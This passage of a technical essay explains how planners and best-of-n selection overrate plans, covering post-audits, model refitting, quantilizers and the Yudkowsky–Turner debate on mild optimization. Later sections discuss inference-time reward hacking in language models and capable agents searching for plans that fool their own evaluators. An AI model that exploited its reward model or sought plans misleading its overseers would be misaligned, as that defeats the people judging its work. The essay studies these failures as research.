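Post-audits help only if outcomes arrive in time and are clear enough to interpret. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen's 1983 study covered Gulf leases that companies had bought between 1954 and 1969. Only 22% of the leases were profitable, so a company with only a few could learn little from its average return. The price of oil also rose from $3 to $35 a barrel between 1970 and 1981, which could make an overestimate of the oil in the ground look like a good forecast.

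Finally, the company must survive its mistakes. If the first overrated project bankrupts it, there will be no next forecast to correct.

### Twenty rounds of feedback

An experiment by Weiner, Bazerman and Carroll shows that people may learn little even when they see the results immediately and mistakes are cheap. It used the takeover problem described earlier, in which shares are worth between $0 and $100 to their owners and 50% more to the buyer. According to Thaler, 69 business students played 20 rounds for money. After each round, a computer showed each student the company's true value, whether the owners had accepted the bid, and how much the student had gained or lost.

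The five students who learned to bid a dollar or less began to do so in the eighth round on average. The others showed no sign of learning, and the average bid rose in the last few rounds.

The feedback was hard to interpret. At a bid of $60, the owners accept about 12 times in 20 rounds, and about four of those deals make money, up to $30 a share. The accepted deals lose an average of $15 a share, but a student would see this only by adding up the results.

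Even that student would have trouble, because each correction changes which companies the student can buy. The audit shows that companies bought for $60 are worth $45 on average. But if the student then bids $45, owners whose shares are worth more than that will refuse, and the average value of the companies bought falls to $33.75. Repeated audits eventually solve this problem, because each lowers the bid by a quarter, but it takes 15 audits to get from $60 to below $1. Each audit also needs several accepted deals, so 20 rounds are far too few. The five successful students probably worked out the principle instead.

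### One plan corrected, another chosen

Correcting a planner's scores also changes which plan it chooses. Suppose a planner can choose among four plans, and each time it carries one out, an audit replaces that plan's score with its true value.

| Search | Plan chosen | Score before the audit | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | B | 8.5 | 2 |
| 3 | C | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | D | 6.5 | 6 |

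The first audit lowers A's score to 3, so the planner turns to B, which it also overrates. It tries three bad plans before reaching D, the best one. If 90 overrated plans ranked ahead of D, the planner could fail 90 times before trying it.

A company's usual correction wouldn't help here, because subtracting the first audit's shortfall of 6 from every score leaves A in first place.

Auditing each plan separately can also stop too early. If the model had given D a score of only 3.5, the planner would have settled on C, whose audited value of 4 beats every remaining score. It would never have tried D or discovered that D was underrated. Audits of chosen plans therefore correct overestimates much more reliably than underestimates. Once the planner settles on an audited plan, its regret is at most the amount by which the model underrates the best plan.

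A planner with a continuum of plans can't audit them one by one. Engineers instead refit the world model by training it further on the observed results, so what it learns from A also changes the scores of similar plans. If the 90 overrated plans fall into five groups, and the plans within each group have nearly the same error, one failure from each group might be enough to correct all 90 scores.

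Replanning after each action doesn't do this. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested a planner that looked five steps ahead. It succeeded in 23% of episodes when it saw only the first image and then relied on its predictions, and in only 30% when it replanned after observing the real result of each action. The new observations corrected the planner's starting point but left its model unchanged. The paper attributes the small gain to the short horizon, since the planner still compared the result of five imagined steps with a distant goal.

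### When repeated refitting works

The new data should come from states that the planner itself reaches, because the error in a policy's predicted value depends on the model's average error in the states that the policy actually visits. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) shows this with a version of the simulation lemma. If the model is accurate in those states, the policy's real value can't fall far below its predicted value. Regret also depends on how well the model predicts the value of the best policy, which may visit other states, just as the planner in the example never tried D.

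Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that repeated refitting can deal with both errors. They first consider a model that engineers fit only once. A policy's *mismatch* is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the policy encounters them and how often the training data contain them. If the planner finds the best policy under the model, then compared with any other policy it loses at most

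½ × (mismatch of the chosen policy + mismatch of the other policy) × *K* × ε.

Here ε is the model's average error on the training data, measured as the total difference between predicted and true probabilities. With a discount factor γ and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, *K* is γ/(1 − γ)², which is 90 when γ is 0.9.

Engineers can keep the other policy's mismatch small by recording good behavior, but they can't know the chosen policy's mismatch in advance. It may be very large, because the planner tends to choose plans that lead to states where scarce data make the model too optimistic. If the chosen policy's mismatch is 100, the other's is 2, and ε is 0.001, the bound is about 4.6, almost half of the highest possible total reward of 10.

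Ross and Bagnell's method repeats three steps:

1. Find the best policy under the current model.
2. Collect new data, half from running that policy and half from an exploration source, such as an expert with some random noise added.
3. Refit the model to all the data collected so far.

Half of each new batch comes from the current policy, so a state that the policy visits often can't be rare in that batch. The chosen policy's mismatch therefore drops out of the bound. After enough rounds, the loss is at most

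mismatch of the other policy × *K* × ε,

where ε is now the average error of the best single model on the combined data. With the same numbers, this is 0.18. But the combined data include the states that the planner was drawn to, and these may be harder to fit. If no model of the chosen type can fit them, ε stays large and the guarantee is weak. Ross and Bagnell conclude that the method either finds good policies or reveals that the engineers need a different type of model.

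The guarantee applies to the best policy from all the rounds, or to one picked from them at random. Ross and Bagnell don't prove that the last policy is good, because the sequence may never settle. If engineers test each policy and pick the one that scores best, they are again choosing the highest of several noisy estimates, so they need a fresh test to forecast how well it will perform. The proof also requires that the refitting rule eventually does as well, on average, as the best single model in hindsight. Such rules exist for linear models, but nobody has a similar general guarantee for large neural networks.

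Jiang also points out that the theory measures errors in probabilities, while engineers often train a model to predict a single next state as close as possible to the real one. A small distance between the predicted and real states guarantees an accurate value estimate only if the value changes smoothly from state to state.

Ross and Bagnell tested their method on a simulated helicopter that had to hover and fly a circular maneuver. It beat fitting the model once on data from each of three exploration sources, and at hovering it eventually outperformed the expert controller. A similar earlier method, which used expert data only in the first round, improved at first and then leveled off because it had too little data on good flying from sources other than its own policies.

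### SAFER's online refinement

Qu and colleagues' car planner has a refinement stage that closely resembles this procedure. They first trained its world model on 22 million simulated steps recorded by other drivers, many of them deliberately bad. The planner then drove for a million steps, or about 28 hours, in the same four simulated towns. After every 256 steps, the program updated the model 32 times. Half of each training batch came from the original recordings and half from the planner's recent driving.

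The updates changed the predictions of future states, rewards and collisions, but not the long-term value estimate, because the expert that had supplied its training targets was no longer available. The planner scored plans with slowly changing copies of the reward and collision predictors, so that its goals wouldn't shift with every update. These copies learn from the same data, so they are not fresh estimates.

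The researchers tested each version on 76 routes, three times each. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. Collisions and red lights run are counted per 100 kilometers.

| Version | Driving score | Vehicle collisions | Pedestrian collisions | Red lights run | Episodes that ended with the car stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refinement | 0.70 | 28.3 | 12.7 | 4.3 | 4.8% |
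| Refining only the predicted states | 0.72 | 22.7 | 14.7 | 1.0 | 8.3% |
| Full refinement, halfway | 0.74 | 20.7 | 10.8 | 2.1 | 11.0% |
| Full refinement | 0.77 | 20.6 | 8.8 | 1.3 | 6.6% |

Full refinement raised the driving score by 0.07, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.12. Refining only the predicted states produced no clear gain. An audit can therefore miss much of the problem if it corrects the predicted outcomes but not how the model scores them.

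The gain was also limited to the towns where the planner had practiced. The driving score didn't change in two towns that were missing from all the training data. The premise of comparable projects applies here too, because what the model learned on familiar streets didn't carry over to new ones.

The comparison doesn't show that the planner's own driving is better training data than other new data, because no version was trained on an equal amount of new driving by someone else. The full refinement results also come from a single training run, so another run might have gained more or less.

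The researchers then looked for situations the original recordings covered poorly and found that few of the collisions involved pedestrians. They added 6.5 million steps by other simulated drivers, some with pedestrians stepping into the road, and repeated all the training. Pedestrian collisions fell further, from 8.8 to 5.5 per 100 kilometers, although the car got stuck more often and the driving score didn't clearly improve.

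Even this final version had 68 collisions while moving. In the last 1.6 seconds before impact, the model's predicted chance of a collision rose above 50% in only about 5% of cases. The researchers had earlier tested a previous version on recorded collisions by other drivers, and its prediction was above 50% in at least 95% of cases throughout the last second. Those recordings were part of its training data, which made the test easier. But selection would also produce this contrast, because the planner avoids the collisions that its model predicts, and those that still happen are mostly ones the model missed.

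### Other tests of refitting

*Simulation Distillation* (2026) refitted world models to data from real robots. A four-legged robot trained in simulation had to cross sloping panels covered in Teflon. Its model at first predicted that a foot would hold where it actually slipped. After training on the robot's own attempts, the model predicted the slip, its error on a separate run fell by three quarters, and the planner chose a different gait.

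In contrast to SAFER, refining only the predicted states clearly improved results on this task and three others. The reward and value estimates from simulation still distinguished good attempts from bad ones, although they could limit further progress, according to the paper.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* reports a mostly negative result. The researchers planned by gradient search, carried out the plans in a simulator and trained the world model on what happened. The success rate stayed at 76% on PushT and 80% on Wall, and rose from 68% to 88% in a maze. Even in the maze, the gap between predicted and actual distance from the goal didn't shrink.

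Correcting one plan's score may leave misleading slopes around it that a gradient search can follow. The researchers found that refitting barely smoothed the score. Another method did better on all three tasks. It made small changes to the recorded states and actions, chosen to make the model's predictions as wrong as possible, and trained the model on the changed data. This smoothed the score and reduced the gap.

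The original data can still matter when a model is refitted. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) trained models of three physical systems, then corrected them on states the models had predicted. Errors were three to nine times as large when training used only these corrections as when it mixed them, at a weight of 10%, with the original data. No planner chose these states, so the experiment supports the need for a mixture but not any particular proportion.

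An audit can also work without refitting if the error has a stable cause. A car's controller may not follow a planned path exactly, and different controllers deviate differently. *Plans Are Not Executions* (2026) compares planned paths with the paths the car took, infers how its controller behaves, and adjusts the model's later predictions to match. This improved planning with controller settings the method had not encountered, especially in difficult traffic. Each trip provides information about the same controller, so the correction stays useful when the planner picks a different plan.

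### Plans with only one attempt

If a plan is irreversible and nobody will ever try a similar one, its post-audit comes too late to help. A fresh estimate can still help, as long as the decision-maker has chosen beforehand how to respond to a bad one.

Suppose a planner proposes a plan worth −5, while doing nothing is worth 0. An independent check estimates the plan's value with an error that has a standard deviation of 3, and the planner may go ahead only if the estimate is above 0. The bad plan has about a 5% chance of passing. That is the total risk if the planner does nothing after a rejection, but if it can keep submitting equally bad plans, each with a new independent check, the chance that one passes within 20 attempts is 62%.

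Engineers can also collect failures in simulation, where they do no harm. The original recordings for SAFER contain more than 30,000 simulated collisions, and the model learned from them before the planner first drove. This training protects a real car only against failures that the simulator reproduces correctly.

Some irreversible plans have an early stage that can reveal the error while there is still time to stop. For example, braking lightly well before a wet junction shows how well the road grips, so the car can slow down sooner. But if the first warning comes after the irreversible step, the decision has to be based on estimates made beforehand.

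## Limiting the search

An analyst choosing among three projects can only pick one that somebody thought worth listing. A planner's designers can impose a similar limit on purpose. They can have it score fewer plans, make it pick at random among the better ones, or rule out complicated plans. All of these reduce the harm from errors in the world model, but they also make the planner miss good plans.

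### The best of *n* plans from a trusted source

Suppose a network that imitates a careful driver proposes plans for a car. Its plans rarely end badly, though few are excellent. The planner draws *n* of them, scores each one with the world model, and carries out the highest-scoring one.

Give every plan a loss that is never negative, such as the damage it would cause or the size of the model's error on it. The chosen plan is one of the *n*, so its loss can't exceed the sum of all *n* losses. On average, that sum is *n* times the average loss of a single proposal. Therefore

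expected loss of the chosen plan ≤ *n* × average loss of the network's plans.

This bound would hold whatever the scores were, even if the world model always gave the most harmful plan the highest score.

Given the model's average error on typical plans, the bound limits how far chosen plans can fall short of their scores on average. If the model's scores for the network's plans are off by 0.05 on average, the best-scoring of ten plans will fall short of its score by at most 0.5 on average. For the best of 9,000, the limit is 450, which is probably too large to be useful.

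Rare, large errors can bring the loss close to this limit. In the earlier example with 10,000 plans, the model overestimates one plan by 5 and ranks it first. The model's average error over all the plans is 0.0005. A planner that chooses the highest-ranked of ten plans drawn at random picks the overestimated plan about once in 1,000 decisions, so its expected disappointment is 0.005, ten times the average error.

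Every candidate must come from the trusted source, which rules out most of the planners described so far. The cross-entropy method can meet this condition only in its first round, because later rounds draw from a distribution that the scores have shaped. A gradient search can start from a typical plan and end at one that the network would almost never propose.

Someone also has to know the average loss. If one proposal in 10,000 leads to a serious crash, a test of 500 proposals will include no such crash 95% of the time.

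### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A *quantilizer* ranks the plans in a trusted distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. According to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), picking from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as following the trusted distribution, and picking from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much.

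The average loss among the top fraction *q* of plans is at most 1/*q* times the average over all plans, because those plans can't account for more than all of the loss. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times the overall average, which is reached only when the other 99% of plans have no loss.

A planner can apply the rule by drawing *N* plans and picking at random from the *k* with the highest scores. Each of those *k* plans has a 1/*k* chance of being picked, so the expected loss is at most the total loss of all *N* plans divided by *k*. On average, that bound is *N*/*k* times the loss of a typical plan. If a planner scores 9,000 plans and picks from the top 90, the factor is 100, compared with 9,000 if it always picks the top plan.

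*When to Use Quantilization*, an essay on Taylor's results, explains why no other rule offers a better guarantee for the same scores. Suppose a planner always carries out a plan that the trusted distribution would produce once in 10,000 times. If that plan accounts for all of the hidden loss, the planner's loss is 10,000 times the distribution's average. The worst-case loss therefore depends on how much more likely the planner makes any single plan. A penalty on unusual plans doesn't solve this, because a planner that maximizes score minus penalty still picks one plan.

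Among rules that multiply each plan's probability by at most 1/*q*, the quantilizer also has the highest average score. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, a random plan from the top 1% averages 2.67, while the best of 100 random plans averages 2.51, although both rules multiply each plan's probability by at most 100.

Choosing *q* means weighing the gain in score against the possible loss. Suppose the model never scores a plan below its true value and scores the trusted plans 0.01 too high on average. The chosen plan's true value is then, on average, at most 0.01/*q* below its score.

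| Fraction *q* | Average score | Largest possible average overestimate | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

Picking from roughly the top 3% of plans gives the best guarantee here. With a less accurate model, the best fraction would be larger, and if only overrated plans get high scores, imitation may be the best choice.

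*When to Use Quantilization* also describes cases where other rules do better. If no plan can lose more than a known and modest amount, the planner may as well choose the plan with the highest score. If plans can have unlimited hidden gains as well as losses, only pure imitation has a guarantee. The average hidden effect could then be near zero because large gains offset equally large losses, and selection might keep the losses and discard the gains.

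### Many decisions in a row

The factor can grow quickly when a planner selects at every step. If it picks each of ten actions from the top tenth of what a careful driver might do, the resulting sequence could be ten billion (10¹⁰) times as likely as it would be for the driver. Picking a complete ten-step plan from the top tenth keeps the factor at 10, as long as the car carries out the whole plan without choosing again.

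MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and depend heavily on the trusted distribution. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions with finitely many states and actions. It assumes that the costs of different rounds are independent, and gives an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Quantilizing a sequence is therefore not fundamentally harder than optimizing it, but this setting is very different from that of a car with continuous steering and a learned model.

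### Good plans that a limited search misses

A quantilizer also makes good plans at most 1/*q* times as likely as they are under its base distribution. Suppose one plan in a million solves a task and the model correctly ranks it first. A planner that picks at random from the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. Drawing *n* plans and taking the best has the same weakness. If one plan in 1,000 is a solution, ten draws include one about 1% of the time, 100 draws about 10%, and 1,000 draws about 63%.

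How much a planner gives up by stopping early depends on how the good plans are distributed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a study of choosing among sampled answers, applies the √(2 log *N*) limit to true values instead of errors. If true values are normally distributed, the planner gives up little, because going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the best available value only from 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations above the average, while the bound on hidden loss grows a hundredfold.

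*Search or Scoring?* found that most failures on the block-pushing task PushT, by contrast, were search failures, which a tighter limit would have made more common. Better proposals can ease this conflict, as the learned proposals did in the robot maze, because good plans then turn up within a few draws.

Designers can also restrict which plans a planner considers. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound that separates the benefit from the cost. If the planner finds the policy that its model ranks highest within a restricted set, its loss compared with the best policy of all is at most

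(value lost by excluding better policies) + 2 × (largest error on any policy in the set).

Enlarging the set can only reduce the first term and raise the second. Suppose the best policy overall is worth 10, and the model's estimates are off by as much as 4 for some policies. An unrestricted planner is guaranteed only 10 − 2 × 4 = 2. If a simpler set contains a policy worth 8 and the model's errors there never exceed 1, a planner limited to that set is guaranteed 8 − 2 × 1 = 6, even though the set excludes the best policy.

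Arumugam and colleagues tried this with a learned model of Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a spacecraft must land gently. They trained policy networks with 1 to 2,000 hidden units in the model, then tested them in the real game. Larger networks kept doing better in the model, but their performance in the real game began to fall beyond about 250 units.

Two other restrictions gave the same pattern in small random problems with ten states. One made the planner give less weight to distant rewards, which leaves model errors fewer steps to accumulate, much as staying within the safe horizon does. The other made it plan as if some of its actions would be random, so it couldn't rely on a precise sequence. Intermediate settings worked best, and the planner needed less restriction as the model received more data. The experiments involve planning with a learned model, though the models are small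 by current standards.

### Tuning how strongly to select

The studies below cover selection strength in more detail, using language models. A language model writes several answers to a question, and a *reward model*, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, picks one. This process doesn't involve planning over a world model, so the results show what selection can do but don't measure its effect on a planner.

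*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) examines cases in which the quality of the chosen answer rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows. Its method, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers that have both a reward-model score and a trusted measure of quality to calculate the selection strength at which quality peaks.

The strength of selection can be the number of candidates or, in *soft selection*, the steepness of exponential weights like those Bakshi and Bose studied. Under soft selection, expected true quality peaks where the covariance between score and true quality reaches zero, as in their condition for planners.

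In one test, the researchers generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relation between score and quality for the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, well-tuned soft selection gave roughly 10% more true reward than taking the highest-scoring answer. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, which served as the measure of quality. With some of the small models, quality rose and then fell as selection became stronger, and tuning found a setting near the peak. When a small model disagreed with the larger one throughout, it was best not to select at all.

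The curve can have more than one turning point, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one for any bounded measure of quality. Suppose answers are good if they score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and worthless otherwise. The best-scoring of three answers is good 61% of the time, the best of 30 is good 7% of the time, and the best of 10,000 is almost always good. A method that stops at the first peak would stop at three answers and miss the higher success rate at 10,000.

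### Calibration at the top of the ranking

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a more careful version. Let *Q*(*u*) be the average true quality of answers at score percentile *u*, where *u* runs from 0 to 1. If *N* answers are independent draws, the best-scoring one has an average quality of

∫ *Q*(*u*) *N* *u*ᴺ⁻¹ d*u*.

The weight *N* *u*ᴺ⁻¹ never exceeds *N*, which gives the *n*-fold bound again. As *N* grows, the weight shifts toward the top percentiles. With 64 answers, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile, so a reward model's average accuracy is weak evidence of its accuracy on the answers that selection returns.

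They prove that as *N* grows, the quality of the chosen answer can't have more turning points than *Q*. The quality has a single peak if *Q* rises and then falls, and it never declines if *Q* never does. The formula applies to any score, including a world model's, as long as the planner draws all its candidates independently from one fixed distribution.

A fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores hardly matters until *N*, the number of plans drawn, approaches 1/δ. If the highest-scoring 0.1% of plans are bad, a planner that draws ten plans will include a bad one about 1% of the time, while one that draws 1,000 will do so 63% of the time. Testing a planner with ten candidates therefore can't show that it would be safe with 1,000.

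At very large *N*, Gui and colleagues find much the same contrast between normal and heavy-tailed errors as Kwa and colleagues did. They add an intermediate case, Laplace errors, whose probability falls by a constant factor with each further unit of size. With these errors, the quality of the selected option levels off between the average and the best possible. If error size depends on quality, selection moves toward whichever quality level has the noisiest scores. In one simulation of this kind, selection went wrong even though the scores put about 83% of pairs in the right order.

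Gui and colleagues then tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. One model's choices improved with up to two candidates but had lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by 32 candidates. Three other models did worse with any selection than with none.

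The researchers used half of the prompts to find such failures and choose a limit on *N*, and the other half to test that limit. On the six bad combinations, the limit raised correctness by about 9 percentage points. Soft selection did just as well. Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as the new measure at predicting where a limit would help. The main advantage of examining the top of the ranking is that it shows the *N* at which the failures start.

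The best limit may change when something else does. In a separate test with mathematics problems, the researchers kept the same reward model and 256 answers per problem but changed the format of the model's input. The best number of candidates fell from 64 to 4. Engineers who tune a planner in one town may likewise have to retune it in another, and each time they need true outcomes, so they must carry out plans in a simulator or on the road.

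A selection rule can also be designed so that extra candidates do no harm. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proposes one whose regret bound holds even as *N* grows. Its only setting, β, controls how strongly it relies on the scores, so *N* can be as large as the available compute allows. The guarantee still depends on the reward model's average error and on how often the original distribution produces good answers.

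### The dispute over exhaustive search

Yudkowsky's argument about Goodhart's Curse concerns systems far more capable than these planners. He argues that greater capability makes the problem worse, because more capable systems search a larger space and can exploit smaller flaws. He sees "mild optimization", which stops short of the highest possible score, as one promising response, but warns that a powerful search may find loopholes in the definition of "mild". He concedes that nobody has written down the exact conditions under which the problem occurs. For example, when score and true value are jointly normal and positively correlated, taking the highest score is still the best strategy.

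Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, agrees that searching every imaginable plan for the highest score would be disastrous, but denies that a capable agent has to work that way. He compares a child who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard with a child who wants to work hard. As the first child grows cleverer, he has reason to look for ways to fool her, but the second doesn't, because fooling her gets no work done.

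Turner applies this to an agent that wants to make diamonds and can reason about its own thinking. The agent can predict that searching for the plan it would rate highest will turn up plans that mislead its judgment and yield few diamonds. So it spends its time on something else, such as finding better ways to make diamonds. It will still make mistakes, just as a person in a bad mood may misjudge one of three research projects, but it won't search for the plans it would misjudge most.

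Turner considers the objection that becoming smarter means considering more options, which would bring the problem back. He replies that an agent that already cares about diamonds would foresee this and avoid improving itself that way. Another objection is that the agent may want something slightly different from what its designers wanted. Turner regards that as a separate problem from the optimizer's curse, and solving one wouldn't solve the other. He is also doubtful about quantilizers, asking what the trusted distribution would be and whether any fraction would be safe if every possible plan were equally likely.

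Turner's argument depends on the agent being able to predict where its own judgment fails. The planner in *LeWorldModel* doesn't predict this. It keeps the best-scoring sequences whatever they contain, so its designers have to decide in advance how far it should search. Letting a planner decide this for itself would help only with errors it can anticipate. If its world model wrongly predicts that tires grip well on wet roads, the planner will also predict that it is worth searching for plans that brake later.
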